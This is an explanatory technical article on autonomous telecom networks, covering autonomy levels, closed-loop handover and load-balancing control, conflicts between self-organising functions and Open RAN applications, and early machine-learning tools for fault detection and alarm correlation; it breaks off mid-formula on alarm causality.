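# Resilient and trustworthy AI for autonomous driving networks, the telecom networks meant to run themselves

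## What an autonomous driving network is

An autonomous driving network is a telecommunications network that configures, repairs and optimises itself with little human work. "Driving" here refers to the network running itself, not to cars. David Wang, an executive director of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, introduced the idea in a speech in Geneva in September 2018 (Huawei, 2018). He pointed to driverless metros and Google's self-driving cars and argued that phone companies needed similar automation because the cost of running their networks was growing faster than their revenue.

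Standards bodies dropped "driving" from the name and call the same idea an "autonomous network". In May 2019 the TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, published a white paper titled *Autonomous Networks*, edited by Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues (2019). 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, uses the same term. Its definition, in ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), is a telecom system, including its management software, that can govern itself "with minimal to no human intervention". Huawei still sells its products under the older name, "autonomous driving network", which misleads people. For example, a news site about Chinese electric cars covered one launch under the headline *Huawei unveils AI-powered autonomous driving solution ADN*.

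The levels also came from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first published in January 2014, grades vehicles from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Huawei's *Key Scenarios of Autonomous Driving Mobile Network*, a white paper from late 2018, presents its own scale as a counterpart to the car scale and labels the work that software takes over as hands, eyes and minds. The analogy is loose because a car has one driver and one road ahead of it, while a national operator has many thousands of machines of different ages and makes, with separate teams for each kind. Software can therefore run one job while people do the next by hand.

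### The parts, and what they report

A video call from a phone first reaches a base station. The base stations and their controllers make up the radio access network (RAN), and the area one radio transmitter serves is called a cell. The call then travels over the transport network, which consists of the optical fibre, radio links and routers that connect thousands of sites. Next it reaches the core, where software checks who the subscriber is, sets up the connection, tracks the phone as it moves and passes the traffic on to the internet. Home broadband uses fibre or copper instead of the radio link but shares much of the rest. Engineers call each of these parts a domain, and each usually has its own management software and specialists.

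Staff in the operations centre oversee all of it. They watch for alarms, open repair tickets, send technicians to sites and change settings, and they do most of this through the management systems.

Autonomous driving networks take in telemetry, which is the counters, alarms and logs that network equipment reports about itself. A counter might record how many calls a cell dropped in the last 15 minutes. Phones report signal strength, and databases hold facts that no machine measures, such as an antenna's height and tilt.

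Telemetry has gaps because fibres, connectors and many antenna parts contain no electronics that could raise an alarm. Boasman-Patel and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the problems behind network faults to such passive equipment, including ageing or bent fibre and loose ports. These faults show up only as changes in signals measured by other devices, so they have to be inferred from patterns in that data. This is a large part of the technical case for machine learning here.

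### One closed loop

In a closed loop, software measures the network, decides, acts and measures again without a person in between. Suppose cell A, next to a railway station, fills up at six in the evening while its neighbour B is half empty.

**Measure.** Base stations send each other reports on how busy they are. For example, 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, lists the contents of reports between 5G and 4G cells as available capacity, the number of connections and active users, and the state of the radio resources. Phones report how strongly they receive A, B and other neighbours.

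**Analyse.** The software works out whether A really has too much traffic, whether the peak will last, and which neighbour has room.

**Decide.** It picks the neighbour and settles how much traffic to move.

**Act.** There are two ways to do it. Cell A can hand particular users over to B because of load, and B then checks whether it can admit them. Or the two cells can shift the border between them. As Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025) at Ericsson set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, a phone asks to move from A to B once the following has held for a set time:

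signal from B − signal from A > general offset + hysteresis + individual offset for the pair A–B

The general offset and the hysteresis (a margin against dithering) are the same for all cells on a frequency. The last term belongs to this pair alone, so it is the natural one to turn. If the first two add up to 3 decibels and the pair's own offset is zero, B has to be more than 3 dB stronger before a phone leaves A. Set the pair's offset to −2 and 1 dB is enough. Phones near the edge now leave the crowded cell sooner. (Some papers write the term with the opposite sign.)

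Then the loop starts again: did A empty, did B fill, did calls drop?

The setting can make handovers happen too late or too early. *Data-Driven Cellular Mobility Management via Bayesian Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two standard 3GPP configurations at opposite ends of this trade-off. One requires a 3 dB advantage for 480 milliseconds, which prevents needless handovers but can keep a phone on its current cell until the link fails. The other requires an advantage of only −1 dB for 40 milliseconds, which avoids late handovers but causes "ping-pong", where a phone switches to the neighbouring cell and straight back.

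None of this needs machine learning. Operators have run such loops on fixed rules since 4G, under the name self-organising networks. Alizadeh and colleagues describe one that adjusts the same individual offset to prevent dropped links. It counts the handovers that came too early and those that came too late, weights them by seriousness, and divides the difference by the total number of handovers. If early handovers lead by more than about 1%, the loop raises the offset by 1 dB; if late ones do, it lowers the offset by 1 dB; otherwise it makes no change. Their setup limits the offset to between −8 and +8 dB, because they consider the standard's range of −24 to +24 dB unsafe in practice.

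A learned model can take over the analysis, the decision or both. According to a 3GPP working draft on machine learning in the RAN, the reason to use one is that current and past load are a poor guide when traffic changes quickly. Users whom cell A sends to cell B may start heavy downloads a moment later and overload B. The model forecasts load from the load of both cells, the phones' measurements, and the phones' positions and likely paths. It also chooses a target cell and lists the users to move, then receives feedback on how those users fared. The model can be trained in the operator's management system or in the base station, and it runs in the base station. Load balancing was one of three uses that the 3GPP study examined. Centonza's *RAN3 Completes AI & ML Support Study* lists the others as energy saving and the choice of cell for users on the move.

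3GPP standardises the data that goes in and out of the models but leaves the models themselves to the vendors, which Centonza defends as good for competition. The drawback is that cell A may receive a forecast of cell B's load from another company's model, and the specification does not have base stations exchange any indicator of how well that model performs. Cell A would have to find out by comparing the forecasts with what cell B later reports.

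In his talk *Autonomous Driving SLICES*, Rossi (2021), Huawei's technology chief for network AI, summed up the company's aim as taking humans out of the fast loop and keeping them in the slow one. In the fast loop, software makes routine decisions in seconds or less. In the slow loop, people set goals and limits and carry out reviews over hours or days. Plenty of work falls between the two. For example, under the rule for the individual offset, software has to wait tens of minutes after each change to collect enough handovers to judge it, and nobody would want to do that by hand for every pair of cells in a country.

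### The levels

3GPP divides the work of running a network into execution, awareness (collecting and cleaning telemetry), analysis, decision and intent handling. An intent is a goal that doesn't specify how to reach it, such as keeping video calls clear in a certain district. A network's level of autonomy depends on which of these tasks people do and which the network does itself. The level names below are the TM Forum's, and the division of tasks is 3GPP's.

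| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Helps with monitoring at most | Everything else |
| L1, assisted | Part of the execution and data collection, under rules that people wrote | The rest of both, and all analysis, decisions and goals |
| L2, partial autonomy | All execution; part of the monitoring and analysis | The rest of the analysis; all decisions and goals |
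| L3, conditional autonomy | All execution and monitoring; part of the analysis and decisions, under rules that people wrote | The remaining decisions; all goals |
| L4, high autonomy | All execution, monitoring, analysis and decisions; part of the translation of goals into rules | State the goals and the limits on how software may interpret them |
| L5, full autonomy | The whole workflow, in every scenario | None of the routine work |

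The 2019 TM Forum table is slightly stricter at the lower levels. It assigns all awareness at L1 and all analysis at L2 to people.

Fault handling shows how the levels differ. In Huawei's 2018 account, tools at L1 reduce the number of alarms, but experts set the thresholds by hand. At L2 software groups related alarms and finds their common cause. At L3 it also sends the ticket to the right team and makes what repairs it can remotely, and at L4 it predicts faults and fixes them before they occur. Boasman-Patel and colleagues give a repair time for each level up to L4: weeks at L0, days at L1, hours at L2, minutes at L3 and seconds at L4. At L5 "services never fail", which is a slogan that an engineer could not test.

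The step from L3 to L4 matters most for safety because it removes the last routine human decision. ETSI's text says that a decision reviewed by a human takes priority over the software's at every level. However, this rule helps only if someone is watching, and L4 is designed to make that usually unnecessary.

The scale grades how much of the work is done by the network rather than by people. It doesn't include an error rate, so a network could reach L4 and still do the work badly. The scale also applies task by task. In 2018 Huawei placed the industry below L2 for fault handling but between L2 and L3 for radio optimisation, so a single level for a whole operator is some kind of average over such scores. Operators still set targets this way, and China Mobile, Vodafone and MTN each announced a target of L4 by 2025.

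### Why operators want it

The first reason to automate a network is its complexity. An operator may run 2G, 3G, 4G and 5G side by side, on many frequency bands, with settings that interact. Huawei's current product page, *Autonomous Driving Network (ADN)*, reports that the number of objects each staff member maintains has grown more than tenfold.

In a 2018 survey of 76 mobile operators by the research firm Analysys Mason, almost 80% placed lower running costs among their top three reasons for automating with AI. According to a Huawei article, operators need about 300 engineers for 10,000 devices, while internet companies need 249 for a million, a ratio of roughly 120 to 1 per device. I would not rely on this ratio, because an internet company's devices are mostly similar machines in a few buildings, while an operator's are on masts and in street cabinets. Automation will not close the part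 of the gap that comes from this difference. A more telling figure from the same article is that 58% of home broadband problems are discovered only when the customer complains.

In a 2018 TM Forum survey of 65 respondents, the most common reason for automating (42%) was to sell new services that need faster and more complicated responses than manual work allows, rather than to cut costs.

The third argument is human error. Rossi showed a slide, with no source given, on which 95% of network changes involve manual operation and manual error causes 70% of faults. If people make nearly all the changes, they will also cause nearly all the faults that come from changes, so the figures don't show how software would have done on the same changes. The 70% also seems to conflict with the 70% that the TM Forum paper, which had a Huawei co-editor, assigned to passive equipment. Both figures can be right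 if they describe different networks, or if a port that a technician left loose counts under both headings. It seems safe to believe that manual mistakes cause many faults, but these figures don't establish how many of those faults automation would remove or how many new ones it would add.

### Robustness, resilience, trustworthiness

People in the industry use these three words almost interchangeably, but they name different things.

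Robustness means performing acceptably on inputs that differ from those seen in training. Suppose the load-balancing model learned from ordinary weekdays, and one evening a stadium near cell A fills with 60,000 people. A robust model would still make tolerable choices, though perhaps not the best ones.

Resilience is the ability to limit the damage from a failure and recover from it. Huawei's 2022 *ADN Solution Overview* gives the example of a backbone network that a single incorrectly sent route can interrupt. After such a mistake, a resilient backbone confines the bad route to one region, detects the loss of traffic and restores the earlier routes within minutes. A network that fails often but recovers quickly can be resilient without being robust.

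Trustworthiness is justified confidence that a system behaves as intended, based on evidence of robustness, security, transparency and oversight. An operator that lets software change backbone routes at night with no engineer on duty is justified in its confidence if the software simulates each change first, records its reasons in a form an engineer can check, and lets an engineer stop it. Under "trustworthy implementation", Huawei similarly asks for explainable analysis before any action, together with real-time simulation. A model that has worked well for a year may be good, but if nobody has examined why it works, the operator does not yet have grounds to keep relying on it.

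### What the models do, and what a mistake costs

The harm a wrong output does depends heavily on where it goes. A wrong diagnosis wastes an hour if it appears on an engineer's screen, but restarts a healthy router if it is part of a closed loop. The tasks below are ordered roughly from those that inform people to those that change the network directly, although at L4 all of them feed into action.

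| Task | What the model does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Flags unusual patterns in counters, alarms and logs | A missed fault lasts until customers complain; false alarms bury staff and teach them to ignore the tool |
| Root-cause analysis | Traces many alarms back to one origin | A technician drives to the wrong site, or software "repairs" a working device while the real fault continues |
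| Traffic classification | Infers which application, or which attack, a stream of encrypted data belongs to | A video call gets the low priority of a background download; malicious traffic passes as normal |
| Forecasting | Predicts load, for capacity planning or for switching cells off to save power | Too low, and users crowd into the cells that remain on; too high, and the operator pays for idle equipment |
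| Radio control | Sets handover offsets, power and antenna beams, or moves users between cells | Dropped links, ping-pong handovers, an overloaded neighbour |
| Configuration | Generates or changes the settings of routers, base stations and core software | One wrong route or parameter can cut off a region, and automation can copy the error to many devices before anyone notices |

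## Self-organising networks and automatic functions that undo each other's work

Computer companies wanted systems that manage themselves before phone companies did. IBM's October 2001 manifesto on *autonomic computing* took the term from the autonomic nervous system, which sets heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM worried mainly that computing systems were becoming too complicated for people to manage, even if companies could find enough skilled staff. It also warned that automating the separate parts would not be enough, just as a faster heartbeat without matching changes in breathing and blood pressure would be disastrous.

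In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described a system in which each part has its own manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes. This is the same closed loop. They noted that the known results on machine learning assumed one learner in a fairly steady environment, whereas each part's environment here would consist mostly of other parts that were adapting too. In that setting, they wrote, "there are no guarantees of convergence."

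3GPP introduced self-organising networks for mobile networks in 2009 with Release 8, one of the numbered editions of its standards. Some of their functions configure new base stations, some tune running ones, and some compensate for broken ones. *From 4G to 5G* (2017), a survey, dates load balancing and handover robustness, the two functions that matter most here, to Release 9. 3GPP left the algorithms to vendors, as it later did with learned models. Some 15 years after Release 8, Korhonen wrote in an overview for 3GPP that operators had still not adopted the functions universally, because most networks mix equipment from vendors whose management interfaces are closed, so each function needs tailoring.

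Vendors and researchers mostly designed and tested each function alone, assuming that functions that worked individually could run side by side.

### One border, two functions

Suppose cell A by the railway station and its neighbour B both use a hysteresis of 3 dB, with all offsets set to zero. A phone then moves to B when B is 3 dB stronger and moves back when A is 3 dB stronger. The 6 dB gap between those two points keeps the phone from switching back and forth with every small change in signal.

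The evening rush begins. The load-balancing function runs every second and changes the offset for the pair A–B, while the handover-robustness function runs every minute and changes A's hysteresis. The decibel values below are made up, but they follow the handover rule given earlier.

| Event | A's hysteresis | Offset A–B | Lead B needs before a phone leaves A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rush | 3 dB | 0 dB | 3 dB |
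| Load balancing lowers the offset to empty A | 3 dB | −4 dB | −1 dB |
| Robustness function detects ping-pong and raises the hysteresis | 5 dB | −4 dB | +1 dB |
| A fills up, and load balancing lowers the offset further | 5 dB | −6 dB | −1 dB |
| Ping-pong returns, and the hysteresis goes up again | 7 dB | −6 dB | +1 dB |
| The rush ends, and load balancing resets its offset | 7 dB | 0 dB | 7 dB |

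At −1 dB, the points at which a phone leaves A and returns to it are only 2 dB apart, so phones near the border switch back and forth. At +1 dB they switch less often, but too many stay in A. The threshold alternates between these two values every minute, while the underlying settings drift further apart. In the last row, the offset is gone but the high hysteresis remains and applies to all of A's neighbours. Phones therefore stay connected to A too long, and calls drop until the robustness function has gradually lowered the hysteresis.

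Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues simulated this pair of functions at those two speeds in *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*. The work was part of SOCRATES, an EU research project that ran from 2008 to 2010. Each cell had 14 ordinary users, and a crowd of 50 more moved across the network at 30 km/h for 20 minutes. Users who got less than the full 256 kbit/s counted as unsatisfied.

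| Functions running | Unsatisfied users (average) | Radio link failures | Ping-pong handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.2 | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| Handover robustness | 7.9 | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Load balancing | 1.8 | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| Both | 1.6 | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Both, with a coordinator | 3.2 | 6.0% | 4.7% |

With both functions on, the network kept all the gain from load balancing but lost the gain from handover robustness. Link failures were slightly more common than with no automation, though far rarer than with load balancing alone. In one cell near the crowd's path, the hysteresis kept changing until the end of the run, long after the crowd had left.

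### Stable alone, unstable together

Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, explained why testing functions one at a time misses this. A small case of their model is enough to show it. Let *x* be how far the hysteresis stands above its normal value and *y* how far load balancing has cut the offset. Each loop pulls its own setting back towards normal, and the other loop's action pushes it away with strength *k*:

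rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *k·y*

rate of change of *y* = −*y* + *k·x*

If *y* is held fixed, *x* settles down, and the reverse is also true, so each loop passes a test on its own for any *k*. When the loops run together, the behaviour changes at *k* = 1. A disturbance dies away with *k* = 0.5. But with *k* = 2, starting from *x* = *y* = 1, both rates are +1, so both settings grow until they hit whatever limit the software imposes.

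Tall and colleagues put these coefficients in a matrix, which can cover any number of loops. Each loop is stable alone if its diagonal entry is negative. The loops are stable together only if every eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part, and that depends on the off-diagonal entries, which a test of one function does not measure.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The usual names for the types of conflict come from the O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, vendors and researchers that writes specifications for radio networks with interchangeable parts. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives an example of each type.

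- A **direct conflict** is one over the same setting. One application assigns a user to a cell, and a moment later another assigns the same user to a different cell.
- In an **indirect conflict**, the applications change different settings that act on the same thing. One tilts an antenna while another changes a handover offset, and both move the border of the cell.
- An **implicit conflict** also involves different settings, but nobody has mapped the link between them. For example, one application maximises service quality for a group of users and another minimises handovers, and they disturb each other in ways that are hard to trace.

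The conflict at the railway station is indirect. It would be direct if the robustness function itself adjusted the pair's offset, as it does under the rule Alizadeh and colleagues describe. *SON coordination for parameter conflict resolution* (2014) studies two functions that conflict directly in this way.

The third definition varies between papers. *ZODIAC* (2026), a paper on detecting conflicts, defines an implicit conflict as one where each application stays within a limit on its own but the combination breaks it. Detectors' scores on "implicit" conflicts therefore may not be comparable between papers.

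### Remedies, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to rank the functions by priority. Under 3GPP's *TS 28.627* (2018), a specification for managing these functions, operators should be able to set such a ranking and receive a report when coordination fails to resolve a conflict. Adamczyk and Kliks tested ranking in a simulation with 19 base stations and 380 users. Giving handover robustness priority cut handovers by over 7%, but the network blocked more new calls. Giving load balancing priority cut blocked calls by over 7%, but link failures and ping-pong handovers rose. Because the ranking is set in advance, the same function takes priority regardless of what the network needs at the time.

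The functions can also be separated in time. Under the same 3GPP specification, a function can signal how long a setting should stay untouched after a change, so that it has time to measure the effect. But the offset rule in the previous section needs tens of minutes of handovers to evaluate a change, and a lock of that length would keep load balancing idle for much of the rush hour. Running the loops at different speeds without a lock does not help much either. Lobinger and colleagues' two functions still interfered with each other when one ran 60 times faster than the other.

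A coordinator oversees the functions and vetoes or limits their changes. The one in the last row of the simulation table prevents the robustness function from raising the hysteresis in an overloaded cell. When handovers get much worse, it also cuts the load-balancing offsets or temporarily switches load balancing off. It brought link failures down to 6.0%, nearly as low as with handover robustness alone, but the number of unsatisfied users doubled and ping-pong reached its highest level of any run.

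The SOCRATES project planned a much larger coordinator, which Bandh (2011) criticised in *The SOCRATES SON-Function Coordination Concept*. To judge a proposed change, the coordinator has to predict its effect, even though the function proposing it has already done so and other functions may do so again. Each new function also adds to the knowledge that must be built into the coordinator, and Bandh doubted that anyone could maintain it with thousands of functions in a network. As far as he could tell, the project had built only a small fraction of the coordinator, and the case studies left out the guard, an early mechanism similar to runtime assurance that was meant to monitor overall performance independently.

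Tall and colleagues proposed a leaner method in which each function keeps running but reacts to a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours' indicators. The weights are chosen to make the whole set of functions stable. Finding them requires an estimate of how each setting affects each indicator, for instance by moving settings up and down and measuring the results. These effects change with traffic, so the operator needs a separate estimate for, for example, each hour of the day.

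They also proved that two loops can always be stabilised without exchanging information, by rescaling how each reacts, but that this is sometimes impossible with three. In the two-loop example with *k* = 2, however, the rescaling has to reverse the sign of one function's reaction, which would make that function unstable if it ever ran alone.

Finally, a vendor can merge the functions into one that optimises everything jointly. Lobinger and colleagues considered this for the two functions they studied but decided against it, because complexity grows quickly with each function added and improving one part means reworking the whole function. Merging also requires one company to own all the parts.

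### Open RAN: control applications from several vendors

Open RAN deliberately removes that last condition. Its specifications let operators buy radio equipment and control software from different companies. The software runs on RAN intelligent controllers, central platforms that collect measurements from many base stations and send commands back. Independent developers can write applications for these controllers, called xApps if they act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and rApps if they take longer.

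Adamczyk and Kliks argue that the older remedies do not carry over directly, because self-organising functions acted on what each base station could observe locally, whereas these controllers can observe the whole network they manage. Because every command passes through one place, software there can inspect it before it takes effect. In their design, the controller catches direct conflicts by comparing each new command with those still in force, and anticipates indirect conflicts using a list of settings known to affect the same thing. It can detect implicit conflicts only after performance drops, by counting which recent commands keep coinciding with the drops, so some users get worse service before it reacts.

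*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) checks for conflicts before applications are deployed. It runs each application in a sandbox, such as an emulated network, under fixed conditions of traffic, movement and location. It uses at least 3,000 samples to build a profile of the statistical distribution of the application's decisions and of the resulting network performance. The software then compares two applications' profiles and rates the severity of their conflict from 0 to 1, based on the area between their distribution curves. A larger area means a more severe conflict. The operator sets the maximum severity it will tolerate. The software admits applications in order of priority and refuses any whose conflict with one already admitted exceeds that limit.

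Their most striking test paired an application that maximises throughput with one that saves energy. Alone, the first delivered about 4 Mbit/s, and the second used about 5 of the 50 available blocks of spectrum. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth, throughput fell by about half, and the network used more spectrum than the energy saver did alone. A table later in the paper gives a loss of 32% for what appears to be the same pair. Two applications with similar behaviour still reduced users' throughput by 16%. A tolerance of 0.25 would have allowed this milder pair, whose severity was 0.21, and rejected the first pair, whose severity was 0.59.

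These numbers need careful interpretation because the applications behind them were not optimisers. Each drew a random allocation four times a second around a fixed average, so they could not react to one another. Real controllers might do worse by escalating, as in the railway example, or better by settling into a compromise. The test network had only one base station, with six phones within 50 metres, so handover conflicts could not occur. The paper does include three applications trained by reinforcement learning, but they shared a goal, and it compares their profiles without reporting a loss from running them together. The experiment does establish that conflicting commands can waste a large part of a cell's capacity even when no learning is involved.

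### Why learned controllers are harder to predict

An engineer can read a fixed rule, such as the offset rule from the previous section, and work out on paper how it will respond to a load balancer. A learned controller has no readable rule, so the engineer has to run it and record what it does, and the results hold only for the conditions tested. Brach del Prever and colleagues stress that two applications may conflict severely under one load and hardly at all under another, which is why they profile each condition separately. If a vendor retrains an application, engineers would presumably need to profile it again.

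Learned controllers also tend to use more inputs. Alizadeh and colleagues note that early handover controllers trained by reinforcement learning could observe cell load and user speed as well as handover statistics. A controller that observes load will respond to a load balancer's actions, even if the two share no settings. The list of related settings that Adamczyk and Kliks's detector uses to find indirect conflicts would not reveal this link.

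The deepest difficulty, which Kephart and Chess saw in 2003, is that a controller learns from the results of its actions, and other controllers also affect those results. If a second application overwrites a command, the first may learn incorrectly what its command did. Unlike a fixed rule, which repeats the same mistake each time, a controller that is still learning builds the mistake into its later behaviour. Training the applications together helps. Adamczyk and Kliks cite an experiment in which two cooperating xApps learned more efficiently and achieved higher throughput than two independent ones. But competing vendors would have to train their products jointly, which becomes harder with each added application.

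### Detecting conflicts between learned applications, 2025 and 2026

Recent research tries to discover the links between applications instead of asking engineers to list them. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) draws a graph with arrows from applications to the settings they control, and from those settings to the performance indicators they affect. Two arrows into one setting mean a direct conflict, and two settings with arrows into one indicator mean an indirect one. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) uses telemetry to learn which elements influence each other, reconstructs such a graph, and searches it for the patterns that define each type of conflict. According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), a related neural-network method called GRAPHICA also identifies the application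 that caused the conflict.

Examples for training a conflict detector are scarce because, as *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) points out, running several applications together does not guarantee that conflicts will appear, especially indirect and implicit ones. *ZODIAC* aims to infer offline the conflicts that appear only after joint deployment. It warns that simply joining models learned separately for each application can produce physically impossible network behaviour, which leads the detector to report conflicts that do not exist. Such a false alarm could keep a useful application out of the network.

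Other work addresses which conflicts warrant a response. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) compares the estimated loss from leaving a conflict alone with the estimated loss after intervening plus the cost of the intervention, and recommends intervening only if the second total is lower. This improves on a fixed priority order if the estimates are good. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (November 2026) tests its method on a direct conflict, the easiest type to detect, in which a coverage application and an energy-saving application both set a cell's transmit power. The triage protects the signal strength that phones receive, but it starts from the detector's report, so it cannot address conflicts that the detector misses.

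## The first learned components, from 2018, and inputs they had never seen

From 2018 onwards, vendors and operators tried learned components, many of which only forecast load, flagged unusual readings, grouped alarms or labelled encrypted traffic. Engineers decided what to do with the output, so at this stage its accuracy mattered more than conflicts between controllers.

Vendors expected deep learning to do for networks what it had done for image recognition. Huawei's white paper of November 2018 covered seven scenarios across the whole life of a mobile network. GSMA's *AI in Network Use Cases in China* (2019), a collection of pilots from the mobile operators' trade association, argued that AI suited mobile networks because it had done well in every field with plenty of training data, and mobile networks produce huge amounts of data every day.

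In a 2018 pilot at China Telecom's Fujian branch, a model forecast which cells would need more capacity over the next half year, with a reported accuracy of 99%. That number means little without the share of cells that needed expanding. If only 1 in 100 did, a program that always answered "no" would also be 99% accurate. The Fujian system could not act on its own forecasts, because changing a live network required more precision and the existing equipment was not automated enough.

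Networks produce plenty of data, but most of it has no labels, meaning that nobody has recorded which readings came from a fault or what the fault was. Rossi (2019) described the problem as "So much data, so few labels" in the keynote talk *Put a Tiger in Your Tank*.

### Constraints on a model inside a network

In *Landing AI on Networks*, Rossi and Zhang (2022) explained why image recognition methods did not transfer easily to networks. Both worked at Huawei, so their account reflects the problems a vendor faced in trying to turn research into products.

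The chips that accelerate neural networks are most efficient when they process thousands of inputs as a batch, but a network often has to make decisions one at a time. A router deciding how to treat a new video call can't wait for thousands of other calls to arrive, because it would have to store the traffic in the meantime and the decision would come too late to be useful.

Most network equipment has only an ordinary processor. Rossi and Zhang list a common ARM processor at about 0.03 trillion calculations per second, using less than a watt. A data-centre graphics card performs between 5 and 21 trillion but draws 250 watts. Small accelerator chips add to the price and running costs of every device. Rossi and Zhang therefore considered it safer to design models that can use an accelerator but run well enough without one. They found model sizes at both extremes, with systems researchers using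 21 or 50 neurons in total and AI researchers using hundreds of thousands per category.

Labels are expensive because only experts can provide them. A skilled engineer needs a long time to find the root cause of a network fault, whereas anyone can mark the buses in a photograph, and web users do an estimated 500 years' worth of such work every day by solving picture puzzles. Faults are also rare in a network designed to work 99.999% of the time, so there are few examples to label. Even the data that exists needs a lot of preparation before anyone can train on it. *The long and winding road to Self-driving networks* (Rossi, 2020) puts this preparation at 80% of the time spent on an AI product.

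Networks also differ in their equipment, so a model that works in one may fail in another. Logs, counters, packets and configuration files have different formats and, unlike images, have no common representation.

Finally, a model needs continual updates because protocols change and disappear, and their labels with them. Rossi contrasted this in 2019 with cats, which have looked the same for a million years. Retraining is difficult because a model that adapts readily to new examples tends to forget old ones, while a model that retains the old ones learns new ones badly. Later, the loss of accuracy as a network changes became a separate research problem.

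### People in the slow loop

Rossi had already stated the rule of keeping people out of the fast loop and in the slow one in a 2019 keynote. Automation brings no benefit if a person has to approve decisions that software makes within seconds. In the slow loop, people can check whether the network works better than before, for example by involving its users. Rossi and Zhang added in 2022 that the slow loop requires explanations, because engineers can supervise only what they understand. They compared AI to a junior colleague who needs coaching at first and less supervision later.

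The rule doesn't fully cover software that acts once a second, which makes 3,600 decisions between hourly reviews. If such software goes wrong, something faster than a person has to stop it.

Rossi did not want learned models in every automated task either, and concluded in the 2019 keynote that automatic configuration needs formal methods with firm guarantees. The keynote's example was a hypothetical "dream model" that is right 99.9% of the time. In 100,000 lines of configuration, it would still write 100 wrong lines, and engineers would have to find them.

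### 9,600 false alarms a day

The same arithmetic causes trouble in fault detection. Suppose an operator has 100,000 cells, each reporting its counters every 15 minutes, and a model tests every report. That makes 96 tests per cell and 9.6 million tests for the network each day. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy reports, the result is

100,000 × 96 × 0.001 = 9,600 false alarms a day

or 400 an hour. Suppose that 100 real faults also occur that day and the model catches all of them. An engineer who opens one of the 9,700 alarms then has about a 1% chance of finding a fault. The model classifies 99.9% of the reports correctly, yet 99% of its alarms are false.

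Cutting this to 10 false alarms a day would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. The example also assumes a single test per report. Testing ten counters separately at the example's original rate would give about 96,000 false alarms a day.

In 2019 engineers usually set a fixed limit for each counter by hand. A newer method, the dynamic threshold, was in pilots. As GSMA describes it, a model learns a counter's normal daily pattern, forecasts its next values and puts a band around the forecast, with a width based on how far off past forecasts were. A reading outside the band counts as an anomaly. This is better than a fixed limit, which can miss a reading that would be normal at noon but is strange at 4 a.m. In a pilot on one operator's load-balancing devices, the method reportedly detected over 90% of anomalies. GSMA gives no false-alarm rate, which an operator would need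 just as much. An illustration from the pilot shows 10 anomalies in one day on a single device. If 100,000 cells each produced that many, engineers would receive a million anomalies a day.

GSMA recommended that operators also consider how far a reading lies outside the band and how many abnormal readings occur in a row. In the example above, requiring two in a row would cut 9,600 false alarms to about 10 if errors were independent, but they usually aren't. A festival can push a healthy cell outside its band for a whole evening, so that every test that evening gives a false alarm. Waiting for the second reading also delays detection of real faults by 15 minutes.

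Another remedy is to make each alarm quicker to check. Rossi's 2019 keynote described a tool for routers that expose nearly 70,000 measurements each. It ranks measurements by how likely they are to explain an anomaly, so that an engineer can check the most likely ones first. For detection, Rossi and Zhang favoured methods that learn without labels, but they thought no single algorithm could handle all of troubleshooting. Operators installing a detector in 2026 still have to judge its false-alarm rate against the number of tests it will run.

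### Grouping alarms that belong together

Genuine alarms can overwhelm engineers as well, because one fault often sets off many alarms. If an optical module fails in a base station, the station raises an alarm for the module, then for the lost connection to its radio unit, then for every cell that unit served. Only the first alarm identifies the part to replace. Alarm correlation means finding the alarms caused by the same fault.

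China Unicom tried this in several cities in Jiangsu province, on the network that connects its base stations. Software searched old alarms for frequent sequences, such as "module unavailable, then radio link lost, on the same device". Experts checked each sequence before it became a rule, and wrong ones went on a blacklist. A simpler filter removed unimportant alarms from the users' side, and another merged repeats of the same alarm on the same port within 10 seconds. GSMA reports the results for four cities; the last column is calculated from the others.

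| City | Alarms recorded | Removed as user-side | Removed as repeats | Removed by mined rules | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 million in a month | 84.1% | 10.3% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| B | 5.4 million in a month | 44.3% | 31.0% | 6.3% | 18.4% |
| C | 0.3 million in a month | 42.4% | 54.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| D | 3.3 million in two months | 11.2% | 63.5% | 7.0% | 18.3% |

The simple filters accounted for most of the headline reduction in alarms, which was credited to AI and averaged over 90% in offline tests. The mined rules removed only 1% to 7% of all alarms, or between a fifth and just over half of those the filters had left. City A still had about 240,000 alarms for the month, or 8,000 a day.

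Rules of this kind record which alarms occur together, not which alarm causes which. In another test that GSMA reports, on a provincial operator's cloud platform, software found 200 relationships between alarms with an accuracy of "higher than 60%", so nearly 80 of them could have been wrong.

### Learning which alarm causes which

Causal discovery tries to work out the direction of cause and effect from the data. For alarms, its output is a graph with an arrow from each alarm type to the types it triggers. Much of the work on telecom alarms uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes others more likely:

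rate of alarm *v* now = base rate of *v* + sum over earlier alarms *u* of α(*u*→*v*) · e^(−β · time since *u*)

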